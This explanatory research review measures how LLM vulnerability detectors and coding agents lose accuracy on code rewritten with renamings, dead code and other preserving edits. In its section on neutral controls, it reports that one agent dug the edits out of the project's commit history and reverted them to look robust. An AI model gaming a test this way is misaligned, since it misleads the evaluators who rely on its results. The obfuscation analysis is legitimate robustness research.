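Suppose a test set has 50 flawed and 50 repaired functions, and a model flags them all as vulnerable. Its explanations give the right cause for 20 of the flawed functions and cite the already repaired flaw for 30 of the repaired ones. Its ordinary F1 is 67%, but its reasoning F1 is 40 / (40 + 30 + 30) = 40%.

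The rules are stricter for flawed code than for repaired code. A model that reports a different flaw in a repaired function gets credit because the function may contain one, but nobody checks whether it does. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trains models to detect vulnerabilities, uses a more cautious rule for this case. Its grader marks an answer on repaired code as incorrect only if the model reports the original root cause, and as "unknown" if it reports a different one, even a flaw of the same type in another place.

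### Rewriting 100 test programs

For the edit test, the team took 100 programs in five CWE classes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++* (2017). The suite contains small artificial programs for 118 CWE classes. The programs compile on their own, and the position of each flaw is known.

The suite's files also reveal which code is vulnerable. In a copy on Hugging Face, *juliet test suite c 1 3*, one file opens with a comment that gives the CWE number and describes the flawed and sound versions. The flawed function's name ends in `_bad`, one of its arrays is called `dataBadBuffer`, and a comment starting with "FLAW" explains what is wrong. The team removed such hints, which would otherwise have leaked the labels, as the annotations in the smart contracts did.

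The 26 edits come from a method that several of the same researchers had built for another purpose. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*, wanted to test models on code that they had not memorised. Their method works in rounds:

1. A language model renames the functions and then the variables.
2. It applies a further edit to the result, such as converting a loop, inserting a function that nothing calls, or moving a calculation into a function of its own.
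3. A compiler checks the new version, and three other models vote on whether it still does the same thing.
4. If the new version is no more similar to the original than the last one was, the method keeps it. Otherwise it discards it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to 15 times. Kinds of edit that have recently reduced the similarity are more likely to come up again.

Rao and colleagues accumulate edits because single edits had little effect. In a pilot, they applied each of the 26 edits separately to two programs from the training data of StarCoder, a code model, and the model still completed 94.3% of the 52 results correctly. After accumulated edits to 100 other programs, its accuracy fell by an average of 24.67%. The search is designed to make the text look different, which is a weaker aim than finding the edit that misleads a model most.

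*Beyond True or False* replaced part of the automatic checking with human review. The team kept the edits away from the lines that cause each flaw, and two reviewers examined the rewritten programs. Human review matters because some of the 26 edits can repair a flaw. Rao and colleagues designed three of them to make code more robust, for instance by adding exception handling where errors are likely. Another edit checks whether a function's arguments are null, which would remove many null-pointer flaws.

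This program, a shortened version of the kind of case the team published, reads memory after releasing it (CWE-416, use after free):

```cpp
void func1() {
    long *data = new long[100];
    for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++) data[i] = 5;
    delete[] data;
    std::cout << data[0];
}
```

After several edits it could look like this:

```cpp
int calc(int a, int b, int c) { return a + (b - c); }

void process_data() {
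    long *block = new long[calc(100, 4, 4)];
    int i = 0;
    while (i < 50)  { block[i] = 5; i++; }
    while (i < 100) { block[i] = 5; i++; }
    delete[] block;
    if (calc(1, 7, 7)) std::cout << block[0];
}
```

`calc(100, 4, 4)` is 100 and `calc(1, 7, 7)` is 1, so the program allocates, fills, releases and reads the same memory as before. The model has to compute these values to determine that the new function is harmless.

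The team's own example has a small error. The original fills the array with 5, but the rewritten version fills it with 11, the result of a function that adds 5 and 6. The edit therefore changes what the program stores, but the use after free remains, so the correct verdict and cause are the same. Renaming also affected the lines that release and read the memory, but not their operations.

### How far the scores fell

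The team gave each model two prompts. They asked whether the code is vulnerable in the basic prompt, and whether it has a flaw from a named CWE class in the guided prompt. The table gives reasoning F1 in percent.

| Model | Basic, original | Basic, rewritten | CWE named, original | CWE named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
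| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 68.9 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 19.3 | 43.8 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.3 | 9.4 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Mean | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The mean score fell by 26.7 points, or half, with the basic prompt, and by 14.5 points, or a little under a quarter, when the prompt named the CWE class. These drops are much larger than those in most of the earlier experiments, but each program had many edits at once, and the score also requires the model to give the right cause. The results don't show which edits caused the drops.

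Not all models trained to reason at length held up better. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each lost about 17 points with the basic prompt, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason before answering, each lost about 46.

Counts recovered from the published precision and recall show that the models failed in different ways. In the next table, a false alarm is a safe program that a model flagged with an explanation the judge rejected.

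| Model and prompt | Right cause, flawed originals | Right cause, flawed rewrites | False alarms, safe originals | False alarms, safe rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, basic | 37 of 50 | 13 of 52 | 20 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, basic | 38 of 50 | 12 of 52 | 22 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic | 36 of 50 | 24 of 52 | 10 | 7 |
| QwQ-32B, basic | 41 of 49 | 31 of 51 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, CWE named | 26 of 50 | 41 of 52 | 25 | 49 |

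DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B found the true cause less often on rewritten code but raised few false alarms on either version. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also found it less often, and their false alarms roughly doubled. One likely reason is that the added functions look risky on their own. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flagged a helper function like `calc` as possibly returning a huge or negative number and so causing an unsafe allocation. That concern would be fair if the arguments came from a user, but they are constants.

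This may also be why naming the CWE class helped. A model told to look for a use after free has less reason to report a doubtful allocation size. With the class named, Grok 4 found the right cause in 37 of the 52 flawed rewrites instead of 13, and its false alarms fell from 45 to 13. But this hint also gives the model part of the explanation it is scored on, so the smaller loss doesn't show that the model understood the rewritten code better. QwQ-32B scored lower on rewritten code with the hint than without it.

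Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 51.5 to 57.8 after the edits, the only rise in the table. It found the right cause in 15 more flawed programs, but its false alarms on safe programs rose from 25 to 49. Much of the gain came from answering "vulnerable" more often, since it flagged at least 90 of the 104 rewritten programs. Excluding Claude, the mean loss with the guided prompt is 16.8 points.

All these figures are more uncertain than they would be for 100 independent programs. Juliet's files come from templates, and the same flaw appears in many variants that differ only in the surrounding control flow. A model that misreads one variant will probably misread the others.

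### Were the originals a fair baseline?

The team does not report whether it scored the original programs before or after removing the hints. If it scored them before, some of the 26.7 points would come from removing hints that gave away the answer, as in the smart-contract experiment, and the effect of the edits would be smaller.

Two things suggest that the original programs had no names or comments that gave away the answer. The published example of an original has a neutral function name, `func1`, and no comments. The weak models also did badly on the originals. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored highest of four models on the annotated smart contracts, found the right cause in only 26 of 50 flawed Juliet programs and raised false alarms on all 50 safe ones. It would probably have done better if the flawed functions had names ending in `_bad`. Neither point is conclusive, but the paper could settle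 the question in a sentence.

Removing hints would not remove a model's memory of the programs. Like SmartBugs Curated, Juliet is public, so part of the loss may again come from the model recognising known programs less well. The rewriting did not remove every trace of the source, since the helper function `printLongLine`, which Juliet programs use for output, appears in both versions of the published example.

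The number of programs does not match either. Recall on the originals comes in steps of 2%, which implies 50 flawed programs (two of the figures fit 49, probably because an answer was missing). Recall on the rewritten code fits 52 flawed programs; 13.46%, for example, is 7 out of 52. Llama 3.2's scores with the CWE class named require 52 false alarms, so there were also at least 52 safe programs, making at least 104 rewritten programs for 100 originals. Perhaps a few originals had two rewritten versions, but the team gives no explanation.

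The four extra programs hardly affect the averages. Even if every model had failed on all of them, leaving them out would raise the mean score on rewritten code by only about 1.2 points with the basic prompt. They matter more for counting flipped verdicts, which requires pairing each rewritten program with its original.

The judge could also have made the loss look larger by rejecting correct explanations. The team measured the judge's error only on explanations of real flaws. The judge might have made this mistake more often on the Juliet rewrites, where it had to match a reference against an explanation full of new names. But such errors would have to be very common to account for the whole fall. With the basic prompt, the ten models together found the right cause in 56% of the flawed originals and 25% of the flawed rewrites. To close that gap, the judge would have to be wrong about at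 least 42% of the answers that did not count as right, compared with 9% on real flaws.

### A lower reasoning F1 is not a flip

DeepSeek-V3 replied that the team's rewritten use-after-free program had no obvious vulnerability, so if it had flagged the original, its verdict flipped. Llama 3.1 8B still called the program vulnerable but blamed the size of the allocation. If it had recognised the use after free in the original, its answer went from a true positive to a false negative though its verdict stayed the same. Both answers lower reasoning F1 by the same amount.

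A changed verdict can also leave the score unchanged. If a model calls a flawed program vulnerable for the wrong reason and then calls the edited copy safe, both answers count as false negatives when the scoring requires the correct reason.

Under the team's stated rules, reasoning F1 can't be used to work out even a minimum number of flipped verdicts, because a "vulnerable" verdict can count as a true positive, false negative, false positive or true negative depending on the explanation. Grok 4's fall from 69.2 to 23.6 could in principle have happened even if the model flagged every program in both versions and changed only its explanations.

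The counts make that unlikely. An alarm on a safe program should count as a false positive only if it alleges the flaw that the program lacks. By that rule, Llama 3.1 8B would have alleged the missing flaw in all 50 safe originals, yet it named the flaw in only 26 of the 50 programs that had it. More plausibly, the judge marked nearly every alarm on safe Juliet code as a mismatch, whatever flaw it alleged. In that case, Grok 4 flagged about 20 of 50 safe originals and 45 of 52 safe rewrites, and at least 23 of its verdicts on safe programs flipped. These figures are inferred from the published scores, and the flip count holds only if 50 of the safe rewrites correspond to the 50 originals. The team could replace the estimate with an exact figure by publishing a flip rate alongside reasoning F1.

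### Reasoning as a graph

The remedy proposed in *Beyond True or False*, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its explanation in a stricter form. The explanation becomes a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps linked by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. There are three kinds of step:

- Source steps copy facts from the code, such as "`buf` holds 16 bytes".
- Intermediate steps infer something from earlier steps and must cite them, such as "the copy into `buf` has no length check".
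- Final steps state either that a flaw exists and how an attacker reaches it, or that a path is safe and why.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training explanations with the known flaw as a guide, and the team discarded those that copied the reference too closely. After pruning steps that led nowhere, they had 4,041 examples of vulnerable code and 4,116 of patched code. They fine-tuned models of about eight billion parameters on these and then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for good ones:

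R = ω₁ · δ_close + ω₂ · δ_final

The first term is a rule-based check of whether the graph is closed, meaning that every chain of steps ends in a final step. The second is DeepSeek-R1's judgement of whether the final step agrees with the known answer. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set how much each term counts.

On 114 functions from SVEN that were not in the training data, DAGVUL raised reasoning F1 by an average of 13.3% over the other methods tested. The best 8B model reached 78.9% with the CWE class named, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap is smaller than the sampling error on 114 functions, but matching a much larger general model is still a good result for a small one trained on this task.

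The team reports no test of DAGVUL on edited code. It also left training on the rewritten programs for future work because producing them takes a lot of resources.

It is unclear whether the graph format would help. A model that must cite a source step for each inference may be less likely to overlook the `delete[]` line in a rewritten program. But a closed graph can rest on a misreading. Given the version of `print_badge` with the length check inside `if (0)`, a model could record the check as a source step, infer that long names never reach `strcpy`, and end with a safe path. The first reward term would accept that graph, and only the second would penalise it. The team could test whether the format helps by running the same 8B model on both versions of the 100 Juliet programs, with and without DAGVUL, and counting changed verdicts separately from changed causes.

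## What a flip does and does not show

Most of these experiments infer that if the verdict changed when the edit left the flaw in place, the model must have relied on a surface feature. *Beyond True or False* states this most strongly: "any performance degradation directly indicates over-reliance on vulnerability-irrelevant syntactic features". The inference fails if the verdict would have changed without the edit, or if the edit changed something else relevant to the answer.

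### Run-to-run variation

Chat models normally pick each token at random, choosing likelier ones more often. At a temperature of zero they always pick the most likely one, which should give the same answer every time but often doesn't. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites work that traced part of the variation to arithmetic on parallel hardware. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

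Before testing any edits, Ullah and colleagues measured how GPT-4's verdict varied when the code stayed the same. They gave it a flawed C program ten times under each of six prompts, at a temperature of zero. It found the flaw in eight of ten runs when the prompt cast it as a helpful assistant and in two of ten when the prompt cast it as a security expert. It found the flaw in four of ten runs under each of two other prompts, and in none under the remaining two. On the repaired version, it was right in 59 of 60 runs.

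*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested 50 models on 50 published vulnerabilities, with ten runs per pair, or 25,000 trials in all. The best model would find 26.7 of the 50 on average in a single pass. The benchmark contains only flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, so this isn't a typical detection rate. The results also varied more than a binomial distribution (repeated tosses of a biased coin) predicts, so error margins that assume one may be too narrow.

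Tools built on newer models vary too. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each scan three times, and no model, including Claude and Codex, gave consistent results, though Gemini came close. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that collects suspicious places in the code and has an AI agent judge them. Ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, reported 243 different locations, and only 56 appeared in all ten. The published figures imply that one scan reported about 134 locations and a second added about 32 new ones, so two identical scans disagreed on roughly 64 of the 166 locations reported by either.

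Models report clear findings more consistently than doubtful ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models' reports with the findings of a scanner made by Snyk, a security company. Of the 158 scanner findings that a model reported at least once, 134 (85%) appeared in all five identical runs, compared with 22 of the 161 other reports (14%). Flips that an edit did not cause should therefore cluster among doubtful cases.

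This problem mostly doesn't affect older fine-tuned detectors, because their predictions involve no random choices. Their verdicts can still change if researchers retrain them, and Weissberg and colleagues found that F1 differed between separately trained copies of the same model.

### Separating the edit from the noise

Suppose a model answers "vulnerable" with probability p on the original code and q on the edited code. Two single runs, one on each version, disagree if the first answer is "vulnerable" and the second "safe", or the reverse:

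P(disagree) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p = q = 0.9, the flip rate is 18%, even though the edit did not change the model's probability of answering "vulnerable". The earlier example with 100 functions had the same flip rate. The rate is 2% at p = q = 0.99 and 50% at p = q = 0.5. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has p and q close to 1, so its flip rate is low however well it analyses the code.

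The remedy is to run both versions several times and compare p with q. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the edited copy with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these from the disagreement between versions leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

Suppose a model calls the original code vulnerable with probability p = 0.9 and the edited copy vulnerable with probability q = 0.5. One run on each version will then give different verdicts 50% of the time. Two runs on the original disagree 18% of the time and two runs on the edited copy 50%, an average of 34%. Subtracting that average from the 50% disagreement between versions leaves 16%, which is 0.4², the square of the true shift in probability. Subtracting only the original's 18% would leave 32%, twice the right figure.

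The excess is a square, so it stays positive even if the edit pushes half of the functions towards "vulnerable" and half towards "safe". Two runs on each version of every function are enough to estimate the average excess over a large test set, but judging a single function takes many more runs. For example, if the model answers "vulnerable" in nine of ten runs on the original and five of ten on the copy, Fisher's exact test gives about a one in seven probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide.

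Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, another version of the paper *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, used repeated runs on a related task, in which agents repair reported bugs. For each of 54 bugs they ran the agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 randomly edited versions. They chose 20 versions over, say, four versions with five runs each because of how the error behaves. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

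(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² is how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν is the agent's own run-to-run variance. It is smallest at K = 1, because each run then samples a new edit as well as a new attempt. The cost of this choice is that it can't show whether one particular edited version was harder than the original.

Average success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark tested, by at most 6.7 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in six. The evidence for individual bugs was much weaker. Twenty runs per condition can only detect swings of about 25 points, and the interval excluded zero in 14 of the 432 comparisons for individual bugs, fewer than the roughly 22 expected by chance.

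Explanations also vary between runs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares free-text answers by collecting many for each version of a prompt, turning them into numerical vectors and testing whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Researchers could use this to check whether an edit changed a model's stated cause.

### Testing a small number of flips

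In the example with 100 functions, ten verdicts went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether losses and gains are equally likely. With L losses and G gains, the statistic is

(L − G)² / (L + G) = (10 − 8)² / 18 ≈ 0.22.

The two-point fall in accuracy is far from significant at the 5% level, which requires a value above 3.84. With 18 flips, the split would have to be at least 14 to 4 to reach that threshold.

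This test measures only the net change. Even if the edit caused all 18 flips, the statistic would still be 0.22. Researchers can check whether the edit caused any flips by submitting the original code a second time and counting the flips between the two identical submissions. If that also gives about 18, the edit has no visible effect.

A small sample also leaves the flip rate itself uncertain. For an observed share f in n cases, Wilson's 95% interval is

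[f + z²/2n ± z √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Many of Ullah and colleagues' results for a single combination of model, prompt and edit come from 12 programs, so a difference between no flips and two flips means little. Two flips in 12 is an observed rate of 17%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 45%, while the interval for no flips in 12 runs from 0 to 24%. A larger sample narrows the interval, and 18 flips in 100 programs gives 12% to 27%.

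### Other effects of an edit

If repeated runs show that p and q differ, something about the edited text caused the change. The script may have repaired the flaw or broken the program, as Hort and colleagues found with many published edits. Researchers can check this by inspecting equal numbers of flipped and unflipped cases. If faulty edits are more common among the flips, they account for part of the flip rate.

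*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* replays one crashing input, which doesn't completely rule out that an edit changed how the program behaves on other inputs. Some of the paper's edits add checks before memory operations or replace fixed-size buffers with containers, so fewer other inputs may trigger the flaw, which would make it harder for any analyst to find.

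An edit can also make code harder to analyse without hiding any cue. For example, a person would need longer to find the overflow in `print_badge` among twenty unused functions. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 16 small Python hacking challenges, where the agent has to recover a hidden string. They used 13 set-ups of models released between June and December 2025 and ran each one five times on every version of a challenge, so each row of the table represents 1,040 attempts.

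| Edit | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditionals that do nothing | 95.1% |
| Added functions that do nothing | 94.3% |
| Added loops that do nothing | 88.5% |
| All four additions, in smaller amounts | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |

The combined edit added about as much code as a single type of edit, so length alone does not explain its larger effect. The agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on these programs as on the originals. Across the whole experiment, which also included compressed and encrypted code, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong answers. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly made the models work harder.

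Giving an agent a larger budget helps show whether edited code misleads it or only takes longer to analyse. An agent that only needs more time should catch up with its results on the original code, but in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly did not catch up. Its success rate on the original code stopped improving at $2 per task. On edited code, the rate rose until $4 and then levelled off, and at $8 it was still about 20 points lower. In a sample of 109 failed runs, only 20% had run out of budget. The rest ended with an input that triggered no flaw, and the agent wrote fewer tokens on average in failed runs than in successful ones.

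A changed verdict does not prove that the model relies on a surface feature. In one example from the paper, two versions of Mongoose, a networking library, differ only in that a developer moved a copying step into a helper function. The agent found the flaw in the first version but not in the second, where it had to connect two calls in separate files. Any reader of the second version has to make that connection. The failure could also be run-to-run variation, since this is a single example.

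Researchers need a neutral edit of the same size to separate the effect of a specific cue from general disturbance. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses this kind of control for medical triage questions. A change to the prompt must first shift the answers more than repeated runs do, and then more than a neutral paraphrase does. For code, the control for a misleading name is a random name, and the control for the `if (0)` block in `print_badge` is a block of the same length without a length check.

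On general question benchmarks, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different kinds of rewording act largely as interchangeable noise. Edits to code are less interchangeable, since misleading and random function names gave different results in tests by Ullah and colleagues.

Models sometimes notice artificial edits, which complicates the comparison. *Beyond True or False* reports that a model explicitly recognised the inserted changes. In experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, one agent searched the project's history for the edits, found them in the latest commit and undid them. An agent that does this looks robust to the edits even though it worked on the original code.

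### Names as evidence

A name can be real evidence about a flaw. Suppose the first parameter of `print_badge` is called `checked_name`. A reviewer who sees only this function might reasonably guess that its callers limit the length of the name. In terms of odds,

odds(vulnerable | code and name) = odds(vulnerable | code) × P(name | vulnerable) / P(name | safe).

If the code alone gives a 50% chance of a flaw, and the parameter name `checked_name` is four times as common in safe functions as in vulnerable ones, seeing that name lowers the chance to 20%. Renaming the parameter to `var0` returns the estimate to 50%. The verdict may therefore flip even though the model weighed its evidence correctly both times.

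Including the callers helps separate reasonable inferences about unseen code from reliance on surface features, because the code then shows whether a check takes place. A model that still relies on the name `checked_name` when the visible call checks nothing has made a mistake. The same applies to short, self-contained programs, such as those in which Ullah and colleagues renamed flawed functions `non_vulnerable_func`. In these cases, a loss of correct verdicts is good evidence that the model relies on a surface feature.

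Agents can sometimes recover the information a name conveyed. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code but only 23.3% when identifiers were renamed. In a further test, the agent rewrote the edited code before looking for the flaw, for instance by choosing meaningful names. When it knew which edit to undo, its success on code with standard edits rose by 25.9 points on average. The information was therefore still in the code, but the agent did not extract it on its own.

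### Remembering public code

With public test programs such as Juliet and SmartBugs Curated, part of a loss may come from a model recognising the original from its training data but not the edited copy. Researchers can test for this by comparing flaws published before and after a model's training cut-off:

loss due to recall ≈ (loss after the edit on old flaws) − (loss after the edit on new flaws).

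*JavaVulBench* (2026) makes this split separately for each model it tests, and its users are expected to report both the overall F1 and the F1 on newer flaws. A publication date is an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen the code, since the function may have been public for years before anyone reported the flaw. The model could then remember the code without having learned that it was vulnerable.

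The evidence so far on recall from training comes from unedited code. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) used 628 samples of Linux kernel code from before 2025 and 206 from 2025, and found no measurable advantage from exposure in training. However, the best detection score was 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there was hardly any advantage to measure. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models made reasoning errors at similar rates on flaws from before and after their training.

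Recall of training data is unlikely to explain the edit results of Ullah and colleagues, because they wrote their programs by hand and the models' training data ended in 2021 or 2022.

### Average and worst cases

A script that applies a fixed rule or picks edits at random measures the effect of a typical edit, not of the worst one an attacker could find. Mahmud and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds on the possible harm.

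In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 34.4% with three edits applied separately, 26.7% with pairs of them, and 20.0% with all three together. The paper did not search for the most harmful combination for each program, so an attacker who did could probably lower the rate further.

A few badly affected cases can also account for much of an average fall. Mahmud and colleagues found that three bugs accounted for about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's 6.7-point fall on one benchmark. The average is therefore little help in judging whether an edit could hide a particular flaw.

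### Newer models and agents

Most results on plain verdicts come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on models from 2026 is *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, which tested agents that can run code. The table gives the agents' average success before and after 21 natural-looking edits, applied one at a time. Some of the post-edit figures are calculated from the relative losses the paper reports.

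| Model and agent software | Original code | Edited code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |

Run-to-run variation does not explain the loss. For GPT-5.6 Sol and six of the more harmful edits, the gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points whether the paper averaged one run or nine. The number of programs is a bigger source of uncertainty. The success rates on original code and under the standard edits are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 20 tasks with three runs each, although an appendix describes a selection of 186. With 38 successes in 60 independent runs, the interval would be 51% to 74%. The rates for reformatting (66.7%),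 turning `if` chains into `switch` statements (65.0%), deleting comments (58.3%) and inserting dead code (53.3%) all fall inside it. Only renaming and turning loops into recursive calls (31.6%) had clearly larger effects.

The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the loss, because the paper kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. Suppose every version of a program, original or edited, is equally likely to give an agent a 90% or a 30% chance of success, so that edits help as often as they hurt. If a researcher runs the agent once on each original and keeps the ones it solves, three quarters of those originals will have the 90% chance. On later runs, the originals will average 75% and the edited copies 60%, a loss of 15 points even though the edits do no harm on average.

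A test of reversed edits fits this explanation. On four tasks, moving repeated code into a shared function lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 50.0% to 41.7%, while moving shared code back to where it was used lowered it to 8.3%. These rates are consistent with six, five and one successes in 12 runs, so they are very uncertain. Task selection is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because Claude Opus 5 also lost a third of its successes and its results were not used to choose the tasks. Choosing tasks without regard to any agent's success on the original version would remove this doubt.

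Surface features mislead an agent differently when it can run code. If the agent wrongly trusts a reassuring function name, running the program can correct the mistake, but only if the agent tests that function. Misleading text can still send the agent to the wrong place. In a repair task that Mahmud and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.5 searched a project for a phrase from the bug report and found several unused strings that had been added by the edits.

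Results for one agent may not carry over to another that uses the same model. On one benchmark in the same experiments, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with a simple agent program and 5.5 points with a more elaborate one. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, the two coding agents, like the plain models, did better after some code rewrites and worse after others.

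No published study appears to have asked models released since mid-2026 for plain verdicts on original and edited code, with repeated runs on both. The agent results do not fill this gap, because an agent that fails to produce a crashing input may still have correctly judged the code vulnerable. The paper also excluded Anthropic's Claude Mythos models because few people had access to them.
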